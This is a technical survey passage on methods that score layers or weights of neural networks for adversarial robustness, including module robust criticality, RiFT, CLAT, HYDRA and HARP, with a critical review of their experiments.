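In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its policy is the network that turns each observation into an action. In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning*, ul Abdeen and Jin (2025) applied synaptic filtering to policies for three simulated robots: Walker2D (which walks on two legs), Hopper (which hops on one) and HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner). They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method that adjusts the weights to increase reward. Each policy network had three hidden layers, of 512, 256 and 128 units.

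They present the filters as taken directly from Pravin and colleagues, but made two changes that alter what the labels mean. Their filters go by absolute value, so the high-pass filter removes the weights closest to zero and the low-pass filter removes the largest ones of either sign. And they compare the filtered policy with the intact policy, not with the share of weights kept:

$$S = J(\text{filtered policy}) - J(\text{intact policy})$$

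Here J is the total reward, measured for both policies either with or without an attack. A positive score now means the policy performs better after losing some of its weights. A network that keeps 80% of its performance after losing half its weights is antifragile under the original baseline but fragile under this one.

Without attacks, the intact policies earned rewards of about 2,000 for Walker2D and 2,500 for HalfCheetah. Under FGSM attacks on the observations, Hopper's reward fell to nearly zero once ε reached 0.5, while HalfCheetah still earned around 1,500 at ε = 2. The paper's account of Walker2D is inconsistent. Its reward is near zero from ε = 0.5 in one passage but levels off at 500 from ε = 1 in another.

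FGSM did more damage than PGD or a related iterated attack, the reverse of the usual order for image classifiers. The iterated attacks may have been poorly tuned. Another possible explanation is that all three attacks are designed to reduce the policy's confidence in its chosen action, and an action to which the policy assigns low probability does not necessarily lose much reward.

ul Abdeen and Jin found the following when they filtered the policies.

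| Filter | Without an attack | Under FGSM with ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High-pass (removes small weights) | Large losses on all three tasks at every threshold | Still large losses |
| Low-pass (removes large weights) | Gains at some thresholds, such as 2 to 4 for Hopper and Walker2D | Slightly smaller gains for Hopper and Walker2D |
| Pulse-wave (removes a narrow band) | Mixed, with gains for HalfCheetah between about 0.3 and 1.1 | Losses at most thresholds for HalfCheetah |

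They conclude that large weights are not always beneficial and that removing some of them can improve a policy. The gains at some low-pass thresholds give this some support. The contrast with the high-pass filter is less informative because most weights are close to zero. Even at a low threshold, the high-pass filter removes most of the network, whereas a low-pass filter with a threshold of 2 removes only the few weights beyond it. A baseline that accounts for the number of weights, like the original one, would have allowed for this difference.

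For HalfCheetah, the low-pass filter produced gains only in a narrow range of thresholds, from 1.11 to 1.32, and only for attacks with ε up to 2.38. Because total reward varies between episodes and there are many combinations of filter, threshold and attack strength, a few would show a gain by chance. One could rule this out by choosing the thresholds on one set of trained policies and testing them on another.

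Hopper's gains under attack call for separate caution because its intact policy has already failed at ε = 2, so any filtered policy that stays upright a little longer gets a positive score. The outdated-attack problem may apply here too. An attacker has to perturb each observation as the robot moves and so cannot reuse stored examples, but it could still compute the perturbations from the intact policy's gradient, and ul Abdeen and Jin do not specify which policy's gradient they used after filtering. If they used the intact policy's, part of the apparent resistance to attack could disappear once the attacker used the filtered policy's gradient instead.

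## Worst-case perturbation of one layer: module robust criticality

Synaptic filtering scores a layer by removing its weights in a fixed order, which may be far from the most harmful way to change it. Module robust criticality searches for the most harmful change within a size limit. It grew out of experiments in which researchers reset layers to earlier values and measured the effect on ordinary accuracy.

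### Resetting layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset only one part of a trained network to its values from before training. Resetting some parts, called "critical", ruined the network's performance, while resetting others had hardly any effect. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, repeated the experiment on ResNet-18, resetting one convolutional layer at a time instead of a whole block. Resetting most layers again made little difference to the training error, but one layer in the second stage was critical. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not distinguish critical layers from the others.

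They turned the experiment into a score by moving a layer only part of the way back and adding random noise. If θᵢ⁰ and θᵢᶠ are the layer's initial and final weights, the score is

$$\mu_i = \min_{\alpha,\sigma}\ \frac{\alpha^2\,\|\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

α is 1 at the trained weights and 0 at the initial ones, and σ is the size of the noise. The minimum covers only values of α and σ that keep the average training error below a chosen limit. Suppose a layer has moved 10 units from its initial weights. If it can return to α = 0.2 and tolerate σ = 0.1, it scores at most 0.04 × 100/0.01 = 400. A layer that moved the same distance but must stay at α = 1 and tolerates only σ = 0.05 scores 40,000.

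Chatterji and colleagues add up the layer scores to get a score for the whole network, which they use to predict generalisation, or how well the network does on new images of the same kind. But their bound on the test error requires moving all the layers at once and keeping the error low throughout, whereas they compute each layer's score by moving that layer while the others stay at their trained values. They point out this difference. The same difficulty arises when several layers are fine-tuned for robustness.

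Which layers are critical also depends on how the network was trained. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) compares networks trained with many methods by randomising their layers, and finds no layer that is dispensable in all of them. One convolutional layer had an average criticality of 36%, but 95% in a network trained with PixMix, which augments the training images. Adversarial training raised the average criticality in proportion to the ε used in training. A layer that is dispensable in an ordinary network may therefore matter in a robust one.

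### The definition and the algorithm

Zhu and colleagues replaced the reset with a worst-case search and the training error with the robust loss. They call each layer a module, and define the module robust criticality (MRC) of layer i as

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i = \max_{\|\Delta_i\|_2\,\le\,0.1\,\|\theta_i\|_2} R(\theta+\Delta_i)-R(\theta)$$

Measuring the change relative to the layer's norm only partly solves the rescaling problem. If all the weights in a layer have the same size, the limit allows changing every weight by 10% or deleting 1% of them. These changes are much smaller than removing the layer, so a low score is no evidence that the network could work without it.

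Computing the score takes five steps:

1. Attack every image once with ten steps of PGD on the adversarially trained network, and store the results.
2. Freeze every layer except layer i.
3. Move the weights of layer i in the direction that raises the loss on the stored images, for ten iterations.
4. Whenever the total change exceeds 10% of the layer's norm, shrink it back to the limit.
5. Subtract the original loss on the stored images from the final loss.

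Step 4 of the published pseudocode appears to contain an error. It measures the change from the trained weights but adds the shrunken change to the current weights, which would let the layer's weights move past the limit. The accompanying text describes the correct version.

On a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the worst change to the last convolution of the second stage raised the robust loss by 0.09 and lowered robust accuracy by 2.86 percentage points. The worst change to a convolution in the final block raised the loss by 12.94 and lowered robust accuracy by 53.03 points, nearly all the network had. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, a rise of 0.09 lowers the geometric mean of that probability by about 9%, and a rise of 12.94 divides it by about 400,000.

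Another layer in the final stage lost almost the same amount of accuracy, 53.05 points, but had a different MRC. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to differences in the probabilities of the misclassified images. The loss can also keep rising after accuracy has reached its minimum.

The paper is inconsistent about how the scores vary between tasks. It says in one passage that a larger proportion of layers is non-critical for harder tasks and smaller networks, but in another that harder tasks make every layer more critical.

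### Fine-tuning the least critical layer

Robust critical fine-tuning (RiFT) uses the score to recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training costs. Zhu and colleagues choose the layer with the lowest MRC, freeze the others and train that layer on clean images for ten epochs. They then mix the old and new weights:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

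They choose the point on this line with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is at most 0.1 points below the original's. The chosen α was generally between 0.6 and 0.9.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.46% to 83.44%, while robust accuracy under ten-step PGD went from 53.63% to 53.65%. Accuracy on images with noise, blur and other common corruptions rose from 73.56% to 75.69%. Across three architectures, the average gain in clean accuracy was 1.21 points on CIFAR-10, 2.02 on CIFAR-100 and 1.87 on Tiny ImageNet. The gain was smaller, between 0.33 and 0.39 points, for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three of four newer forms of adversarial training.

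Robust accuracy stayed unchanged partly because the selection rule rejects any mixture that loses more than 0.1 points. Zhu and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose which trained and fine-tuned weights to keep, so the reported gains may be slightly optimistic. They did not report results under AutoAttack alongside these figures.

Fine-tuning the most critical layer instead is a stronger test of the score. This gave 83.36% clean and 52.48% robust accuracy, a loss of 1.15 points of robust accuracy, whereas fine-tuning the least critical layer lost none. The order is as predicted, but the effect is much smaller than expected, since the two layers' scores differ by a factor of more than 140 and the worst change to the critical layer had destroyed almost all of the network's robustness. Training on clean images evidently moves the weights in a much less harmful direction than the one the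 search finds.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhu and colleagues support RiFT by proving that if fine-tuning keeps a layer within the 10% limit, the robust loss can rise by no more than that layer's MRC. The proof takes one line, because MRC is by definition the largest rise that any change within the limit can cause.

The theorem is about the exact maximum, which the algorithm does not compute. It reuses the original network's adversarial examples (the outdated-attack problem again), and gradient ascent may stop short of the worst weights. Let A be the loss on the stored examples and θ̂ the weights at which the search ends. If the original attack was exact, then

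$$A(\hat\theta)-A(\theta)\ \le\ R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta)\ \le\ \mathrm{MRC}_i$$

The first inequality holds because the stored examples match the worst ones for the original network but can't be stronger than the worst ones for the changed network. The second holds because θ̂ is one of the permitted settings. The computed score is therefore a lower bound on MRC and can't be used as an upper bound on the damage. A layer with a computed score of 0.09 might have an exact score of 0.5, and fine-tuning could then raise the robust loss by 0.3 without contradicting the theorem. Such errors could also put the layers in the wrong order.

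If the original attack was not exact, the computed rise in loss is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the real rise. Suppose PGD finds a loss of 1.0 on the original network when the true robust loss is 1.3, and after the search the stored examples give a loss of 1.4 when the true robust loss is 1.5. The computed rise is then 0.4, twice the real rise of 0.2.

RiFT also leaves out the constraint, so fine-tuning can move the layer any distance. Zhu and colleagues allow this because the 10% limit is an empirical choice that may be stricter than necessary, and because mixing old and new weights may itself help. Mixing does shorten the move, but the result stays within the limit only if fine-tuning moved the layer by at most 11% of its norm when α is 0.9, or 17% when α is 0.6.

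Finally, errors can increase even while the loss stays under the theorem's bound. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, swapping the two probabilities causes an error but raises the loss by only 0.04. So the evidence that RiFT preserves robustness has to come from measured accuracy, and the theorem is at most a motivation.

### Fine-tuning several layers at once

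If low-scoring layers really have capacity to spare, fine-tuning a few of them should recover more clean accuracy at little cost. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the same ResNet-18:

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46% | 73.56% | 53.63% |
| Least critical | 83.44% | 75.69% | 53.65% |
| Two least critical | 83.41% | 75.61% | 52.47% |
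| Three least critical | 83.59% | 75.77% | 52.22% |
| Five least critical | 83.70% | 75.82% | 52.35% |
| All | 83.56% | 75.48% | 52.66% |

Fine-tuning the second layer as well lowered robust accuracy by 1.18 points and did not improve clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the two least critical layers together reduced robust accuracy as much as fine-tuning the most critical layer alone, which left it at 52.48%. The two-layer result was also 0.19 points below the result of fine-tuning every layer, but that gap is about the size of the variation between runs, which Zhu and colleagues put at under 0.20 points.

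They write that clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images were no higher with more layers than with one, but their own figures for three and five layers are higher on both, by up to 0.26 points. Adding layers did reduce robustness.

Their explanation is that MRC measures each layer while the others stay constant, so single scores reveal little about a worst-case change to several layers. They propose extending the definition to groups. For a set S of layers, this would be

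$$\mathrm{MRC}_S = \max_{\Delta_i,\ i\in S} R\Big(\theta+\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\Big)-R(\theta)$$

with each layer held to its own limit. The joint score is never smaller than the largest single score, since the other layers are free to stay where they are. How much larger it can be depends on the shape of the loss. In the simple case where the robust loss is a convex quadratic function of the weights,

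$$\mathrm{MRC}_S \le \Big(\sum_{i\in S}\sqrt{\mathrm{MRC}_i}\Big)^2$$

and the two sides are equal when the layers' harmful directions reinforce one another fully. Two layers that score 0.09 each could then score 0.36 together, and five could score 2.25, although their single scores add up to only 0.45. The robust loss of a real network is not convex, so even this limit may not hold.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Calculating an interaction requires the effect of fine-tuning each layer alone, and Zhu and colleagues don't report that for the second-least critical layer. If fine-tuning that layer alone causes a 1.18-point drop, the two effects simply add without interacting. The problem would then be that MRC misjudged a single layer.

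The rows may not be comparable either. The single-layer result is the mixture that RiFT selected, so its robust accuracy could not fall below 53.53%. Every other fine-tuned row is below that figure, so the same rule cannot have applied to them. This difference in selection may explain part of the drop from one layer to two. Mixing every version back to the same robust accuracy and then comparing clean accuracy would settle this.

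Computing the joint score is feasible for small groups of layers. A standard ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights, counting those on skip connections, which form 210 pairs. To extend RiFT by one layer, one could keep the first chosen layer fixed and run 20 joint searches, one for each remaining layer.

### CLAT: training the layers that amplify an attack

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, fine-tune the critical layers and freeze the rest, which sounds like the opposite of RiFT. But they use "critical" for something else. Their score leaves the weights alone and measures how much a layer amplifies the disturbance from an attacked input. If Fᵢ(x) is the output of layer i and contains Nᵢ numbers, they define its weakness and its criticality as

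$$W_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta}\|F_i(x+\delta)-F_i(x)\|_2\Big],\qquad C_i=\frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}$$

If the weakness is 0.02 after the first layer, 0.03 after the second and 0.015 after the third, the second layer has a criticality of 1.5 and the third 0.5. Dividing by the previous layer's weakness prevents a layer from scoring high for a disturbance it only passed on. In practice, one PGD attack on the network's final output is used for all the layers, so two forward passes, one clean and one attacked, give every score.

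The ratio depends partly on scale and output size. The first layer has no predecessor, so its criticality is W₁, which is on a different scale from the other layers' ratios. Rescaling can also shift criticality from one layer to the next. If an attack disturbs every number in the output by the same amount, the norm grows with the square root of Nᵢ, so dividing by Nᵢ makes the weakness smaller for larger outputs. A layer whose output is half the size of the previous layer's therefore gets a criticality about 1.4 times as high for that reason alone.

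CLAT starts from a partly trained network, usually after 50 epochs of adversarial training. It selects about 5% of the layers (one in ResNet-18, three in ResNet-50 and five in DenseNet-121) and trains them to lower the clean loss plus a penalty on how much their outputs are disturbed. It reselects the layers every ten epochs. In ResNet-50, it selected layers 34, 41 and 48 at epoch 70, then 48, 3 and 36, then 36, 2 and 40.

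When CLAT trains several layers at once, it looks for a single input perturbation that maximises the sum of the disturbances in all the selected layers, so the layers adjust together to the same attack. It selects layers by ranking their individual scores, and no score measures how well a particular group works together. Gopal and colleagues found the size of the group by trial. Accuracy improved with the first few layers and then declined as they added more.

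They compared different ways of choosing the layers on CIFAR-10. These are the robust accuracies under PGD:

| Training | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 58.15% | 56.35% | 53.63% |
| CLAT, most critical layers | 60.60% | 59.54% | 55.37% |
| CLAT, least critical layers | 59.25% | 57.01% | 54.01% |
| CLAT, random layers | 51.35% | 51.44% | 51.03% |
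| CLAT, critical layers chosen once | 57.01% | 54.22% | – |

For ResNet-50, clean accuracy also rose, from 81.38% to 83.78%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.22% to 49.45%. Keeping the first selection throughout gave worse results than adversarial training alone. A layer's score is thus valid only for the weights used to compute it, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

Random layers did 3 to 8 points worse than the least critical ones, although they should do better on average if a higher criticality makes a layer a better choice. Something besides criticality must differ between the two experiments. The comparison with random layers also contains at least one copying error, since its CIFAR-100 figures for ResNet-18 are those of another network, VGG-19. The comparison of the most and least critical layers is more informative. Even choosing the least critical layers gave results 0.38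 to 1.10 points better than adversarial training, so part of CLAT's gain comes from its training objective and not from the score.

Gopal and colleagues report that CLAT beats RiFT on ResNet-18, with 55.37% against 53.65%, but the two results are not directly comparable. They list the RiFT figures under a heading for twenty steps of PGD, whereas Zhu and colleagues obtained those figures with ten. The limit on the attack also differs slightly, at 0.03 for CLAT and 8/255, or about 0.031, for RiFT.

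### Vision transformers and single weights

Neither RiFT nor CLAT worked well on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with attention. In a follow-up paper, *SAFER*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on ViT-S, a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10. Adversarial training alone gave 50.86% robust accuracy, while RiFT lowered this to 45.93% and CLAT to 46.12%. They attribute the drops to the variety of layer types, whose outputs are hard to compare.

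SAFER's replacement score is close to MRC. It uses the norm of a layer's gradient to estimate the largest rise in adversarial loss when that layer's weights move by a small fixed distance. SAFER trains the highest-scoring layers to lower the loss at these shifted weights too. On ViT-S, accuracy rose to 68.89% under PGD but only from 46.37% to 50.12% under AutoAttack, so the PGD result greatly overstates the improvement. Training randomly chosen layers gave 46.19% under AutoAttack, which suggests that nearly all of the gain on this network depended on the choice of layers.

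*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) selects individual weights instead of layers. It averages the absolute gradient of the adversarial loss for each weight over one epoch of adversarial training, then trains only the 5% of weights with the highest averages. On ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, this gave more robustness to all four attacks tested than adversarially fine-tuning the whole network did. The method selects the weights only once, which failed for whole layers in CLAT.

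They also set weights to zero in an adversarially trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10, without retraining:

| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 43.60% |
| Random 5% | 81.83% | 39.48% |
| Random 10% | 66.46% | 32.18% |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 29.82% | 3.70% |
| Highest-scoring 10% | 24.35% | 4.75% |

The score clearly finds weights that the network's accuracy depends on. It is less clear that they are specific to robustness, because removing the top 5% also eliminated 65% of the clean accuracy, compared with 92% of the robust accuracy. The random removals show the same difficulty with groups as the multi-layer test. Doubling the share of weights removed at random from 5% to 10% raised the loss of clean accuracy from 3.21 points to 18.58, and the loss of robust accuracy from 4.12 points to 11.42.

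## Scores learned while pruning for robustness

Most of the scores described so far rate the parts of an intact network one at a time, and they become less reliable when pruning removes many parts together. Pruning often removes 90% or even 99% of a network's weights. Learned scores are designed for this case, because training adjusts all the scores together in a network where most of the weights are already switched off.

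### Freezing the weights and training the scores

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, adapted a technique that Ramanujan and colleagues had used to find accurate subnetworks in random networks. It has five steps:

1. Train the network adversarially, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a score.
3. Keep only the weights with the highest scores, for example the top 1%, and treat the rest as zero. Attack a batch of images on this pruned network and measure the loss.
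4. Adjust all the scores, including those of the dropped weights, to lower that loss. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 20 epochs.
5. Fix the final choice of weights and fine-tune the survivors for 100 epochs, starting from their frozen values.

If the mask m has a 1 for each kept weight and a 0 for each dropped one, steps 3 and 4 look for an approximate solution to

$$\min_{m}\ R(w\odot m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i\in\{0,1\},\ \ \sum_i m_i\le k$$

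Here R is the robust loss and k is the number of weights to keep. There are too many possible masks to try them all. Attacking the pruned network at every step avoids the outdated adversarial examples that weaken several earlier scores.

Gradient descent needs a slope, and a choice between keeping and dropping has none. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.51 changes nothing unless it takes the weight past the cut-off, where the mask jumps from 0 to 1. HYDRA therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which treats the mask on the backward pass as if it rose and fell one for one with the score s:

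$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i}\approx\frac{\partial R}{\partial m_i}=g_i w_i$$

The slope gᵢ is the derivative of the robust loss with respect to weight i at its current value in the pruned network, which is wᵢ if the weight is kept and 0 if it is dropped. Each update with step size η adds −ηgᵢwᵢ to the score. The quantity −gᵢwᵢ is a first-order estimate of how much the robust loss would rise if a kept weight were deleted, or fall if a dropped weight were restored. With plain gradient descent, the final score is the starting score plus η times the sum of these estimates over the run.

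### Starting from the size of the weights

Sehwag and colleagues set the starting scores in proportion to the weights:

$$s_i^{(0)}=\sqrt{\frac{6}{n_{\text{in}}}}\;\frac{w_i}{\max_j |w_j|}$$

The maximum is over the weights in the same layer, and n_in is the number of inputs to each of the layer's units. HYDRA ranks scores by absolute value, so the first mask keeps the largest weights in each layer, as pruning by weight size would. Training is then meant to improve on that mask.

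Random starting scores gave smaller gradients and slower, poorer convergence. With 99% of VGG-16's weights removed, networks with random starting scores reached 36.4% to 36.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.7% when the starting scores were proportional to the weights. With 90% or 95% removed, scores learned from a random start did worse than pruning by weight size alone. A HYDRA score may therefore depend heavily on the size of its weight.

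The next table gives robust accuracy after fine-tuning, first for pruning by weight size and then for HYDRA. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and WRN-28-4 is a ResNet with wide layers.

| Network and data | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 47.7% / 49.5% | 45.2% / 48.7% | 34.1% / 41.7% |
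| WRN-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 53.8% / 55.2% | 48.8% / 54.2% | 36.1% / 47.3% |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 53.5% | 51.5% / 52.4% | 50.4% / 51.7% | 29.0% / 46.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.0% | – | 19.6% / 21.4% | 9.8% / 13.0% |

HYDRA leads by 2 points or less when 90% of the weights are removed and by 3 to 18 points when 99% are removed. Like pruning by size, it removes the very smallest weights, but it also removes some large weights and keeps smaller ones in their place.

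### Scores that depend on the other survivors

Optimal Brain Damage leaves out interactions altogether. HYDRA includes them indirectly, because gᵢ depends on which other weights are in the network at that moment. A made-up network with three weights, each equal to 1, shows how this works. A and B add to one sum, which should be 2, and C alone supplies another, which should be 1. The loss is

$$R=\tfrac12\,(2-m_A-m_B)^2+\tfrac34\,(1-m_C)^2$$

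Only two weights may stay, and the step size is 0.1. Suppose that earlier steps have left the scores at 1.00, 0.90 and 0.80.

| Step | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Kept | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A, B | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | A, C | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | A, B | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 | A, C | 0.50 |

While A and B are in place, their sum is correct and neither score changes, but C's score rises by 0.15. Once C replaces B, the sum is 1 too low, and the scores of A and B each rise by 0.1. The search finds the better pair, A and C, but doesn't stay with it.

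This example also shows that a score gives little information about an individual weight. A and B do the same job and their scores receive the same update at every step, so A ranks above B only because its score started higher.

A score also depends on the number of weights kept. Suppose that D and E lower the loss by 1 together but do nothing separately, and that F lowers it by 0.6 whichever other weights are kept. F is then the best weight to keep if the limit is one, but it should be removed if the limit is two, because D and E are the best pair. Someone who wants a different sparsity (the share of weights removed) has to learn the scores again.

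Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) give some indirect evidence of this in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*. They learned masks at several sparsities for the same network and found that adversarial examples built for one subnetwork transferred poorly to the others. The subnetworks must respond differently to attacks, although poor transfer doesn't show how many weights they share.

### Agreement between runs

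If the scores measured a fixed property of each weight, repeated runs would select mostly the same weights. The closest evidence on whether they do comes from other kinds of pruning masks, in work that did not use robust training.

*Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) trained a network 30 times from the same starting weights, changing only the order of the data. Pruning by size removed different weights in different runs. *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?* (2020) compared five masks for small subnetworks, all found from the same starting weights. When each mask kept half the weights, about 8% of the first layer's weights on CIFAR-10 appeared in all five, compared with about 3% expected for independent random masks. By the third round of pruning, no weight in that layer appeared in all five.

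*Signing the Supermask* (2022) studies learned masks that keep, drop or flip the sign of random weights. It reports that about half the mask entries were similar across 50 runs of a fully connected network. Similarity was higher in the most heavily pruned layers, but two masks that are nearly all zeros will agree in most places regardless of which weights they keep.

*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) avoids this problem by using Jaccard similarity, the number of weights that both masks keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. Two independent random masks that each keep 5% of the weights agree in 90.5% of their entries, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.026.

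One could test directly how well HYDRA's scores agree between runs by learning them several times on one pretrained network, with the data in a different order each time. All the runs would begin with the same mask, so some agreement would come from the starting scores. Repeating the test with random starting scores would show how much agreement the training produces. Comparing separately pretrained networks weight by weight would be less useful, because equivalent units can be in different positions.

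### Minimising sharpness in the scores

In the three-weight example, changing one score by 0.15 swapped one weight for another. A large network has many scores close to the cut-off, so a small update can replace many weights at once and raise the robust loss abruptly.

Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to find scores for which this matters less. They look for a small change z to the scores that does the most damage, then adjust the scores to lower the loss at that damaged point:

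$$\min_s\ \max_z\ R\big(w\odot M(s+z,k)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z_l\|\le\gamma\,\|s_l\|\ \text{ for each layer } l$$

M(s, k) is the mask that keeps the k highest scores. The limit γ was between 0.001 and 0.0075, so z is less than 1% as large as a layer's scores. The method finds z with one gradient step and keeps the weights frozen. It starts after five ordinary epochs, and it increased the pruning time for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 3.27 to 3.96 hours.

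Piras and colleagues added it to HYDRA and to HARP, a method that also learns how much to remove from each layer. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack after fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the new version did better in 23 of 24 combinations of network, sparsity and pruning method. The average gain was 0.7 points and the largest was 1.3, but many gains were within the error bars. For example, the robust accuracy of HYDRA on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity rose from 36.10% ± 1.41 to 37.24% ± 1.20.

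On ImageNet, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 4.1 points. The SVHN results were erratic. For HYDRA on WRN-28-4, robust accuracy rose by 11.2 points with 99% of the weights removed but fell by 5.1 points with 95% removed. The modified method also uses a different fine-tuning procedure, which guards against worst-case changes to the surviving weights, so the results don't isolate the effect of the scores.

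Piras and colleagues measured stability by the share of mask entries that differed between the first epoch and each later one. On ResNet-18 and WRN-28-4, this share was generally lower with their method, but only by a few thousandths. On VGG-16, the original methods were often more stable, yet their method still improved robust accuracy, which makes it doubtful that stability explains the gains. The measure also follows a single run, so it doesn't measure agreement between runs, and a mask can score well just by staying close to its starting point.

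These distances look small because most entries are zero in both masks. Replacing one kept weight changes two entries, so when both masks keep the same number of weights, the share of kept weights replaced is the distance divided by twice the share kept. In HYDRA runs on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10, the distance was roughly 0.05 with 80% of weights removed and 0.009 with 99% removed. HYDRA had replaced about an eighth of the kept weights in the first case and nearly half in the second, even though the second distance is smaller.

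### How much to remove from each layer

HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer, so its scores only rank weights within each layer. When 99.9% are removed, the first layer of VGG-16 keeps about two of its 1,728 weights, and all information about the image must pass through those two, however good the scores in later layers are.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, developed HARP to learn each layer's share together with the scores. A penalty applies while the whole network has more weights than its target, and a minimum share prevents the method from emptying any layer. To separate the two components, they also learned only the shares, leaving the scores at their weight-based starting values, and then only the scores, with equal shares. These are the robust accuracies for an adversarially trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD:

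| Weights removed | Only layer shares learned | Only scores learned | Both learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 46.74% | 39.80% | 48.71% |
| 99.9% | 28.02% | 34.03% | 37.36% |

With 99% of the weights removed, choosing the right share to keep in each layer and then keeping that layer's largest weights worked better than learning a score for every weight. With 99.9% removed, the learned scores mattered more.

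They also gave HYDRA layer shares from LAMP, a rule based on the sizes of the weights. With 99% of the weights removed, this raised VGG-16's robust accuracy from 41.47% to 47.96%, closing about nine tenths of the gap to HARP. Robust-ADMM, an older method that selects weights by size, rose from 37.54% to 46.39% with the same shares, so HYDRA's lead shrank from 3.9 points to 1.6. On ImageNet, however, LAMP's shares made HYDRA worse, so the best shares depend on the task.

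### Scoring or fine-tuning

In *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) argue that fine-tuning matters more than the scoring rule. They removed whole channels from ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileViT-xs (a small network that combines convolution and attention), choosing them at random, by weight size or by one of three more elaborate rules. After fine-tuning, the choice of rule made little difference to clean or robust accuracy.

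An unpruned ResNet-34 had a robust accuracy of 11.94% on Tiny ImageNet. When channels were removed until the network needed about half as much computation, robust accuracy was 12.14% with random selection and 12.67% with selection by size. With three quarters of the computation removed, it was 10.84% with random selection and 13.30% with selection by size. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can't fully make up for the lost parameters once compression passes about 70%.

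These experiments don't include learned scores, and their sparsities are all well below those at which HYDRA has its largest lead. The ResNet-34 also had little robustness that a good choice of channels could preserve. Bai and colleagues themselves use a score closely resembling module robust criticality to decide how much to remove from each layer. Compared with adversarial fine-tuning alone, using this score raised robust accuracy under PGD by 10.3 points in one test and by 0.6 to 1.9 points in three others, though the amounts of computation removed differed slightly.

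The results of Piras and colleagues make it possible to compare masks before and after fine-tuning. The table shows robust accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with 99% of the weights removed.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 24.22% | 41.38% |
| HARP with S2AP | 36.41% | 42.04% |
| HYDRA | 20.54% | 33.24% |
| HYDRA with S2AP | 29.67% | 34.09% |

Fine-tuning shrank the difference between the two HARP masks from 12.2 points to 0.7, and for HYDRA from 9.1 points to 0.9. This supports Bai and colleagues' argument, since networks with masks of very different quality ended up almost equally robust. But on ResNet-18 with 80% of the weights removed, HARP's mask gave 48.88% robustness before fine-tuning and 48.86% after. The choice of weights had already preserved nearly all of the unpruned network's 49.36% robustness.

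### What a good result can prove

High robust accuracy after fine-tuning shows that the surviving weights are sufficient with that amount of further training. It doesn't show that they were the only good choice or that the ranking among them is meaningful. *An Operator Theoretic View on Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2021) makes the related point that two methods can perform equally well at the same sparsity while removing different parameters.

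Measuring the mask before fine-tuning is a better test, but learning a mask is a form of training. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG-16 with ordinary training and 0% robust accuracy, learned which half of its weights to keep, and obtained 43.5% robust accuracy without changing the weights they kept. The high scores identified a set of weights that is robust once the others are removed, not the weights behind the original network's robustness, since it had none.

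Fu and colleagues learned masks for networks with random weights. A ResNet-18 that kept 20% of its random weights was only 2.08 points less robust than the adversarially trained full network. Piras and colleagues repeated this kind of search on CIFAR-10, with 20 epochs and the stronger AutoAttack. At the same sparsity, they got 33.58% robust accuracy, compared with 49.36% for their adversarially trained network. That is still far more robustness than one would expect from untrained weights.

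One could test whether the scores within a layer matter by shuffling the mask inside each layer, keeping the same number of weights, and fine-tuning the shuffled and original networks identically. If the shuffled network did as well, the fraction of weights kept in each layer and the fine-tuning would account for the result. Testing a single score requires a smaller change, such as swapping one kept weight for a dropped one and measuring the robust loss before any fine-tuning. In the three-weight example, replacing A with B leaves the loss at 0.50, even though A has the higher score.

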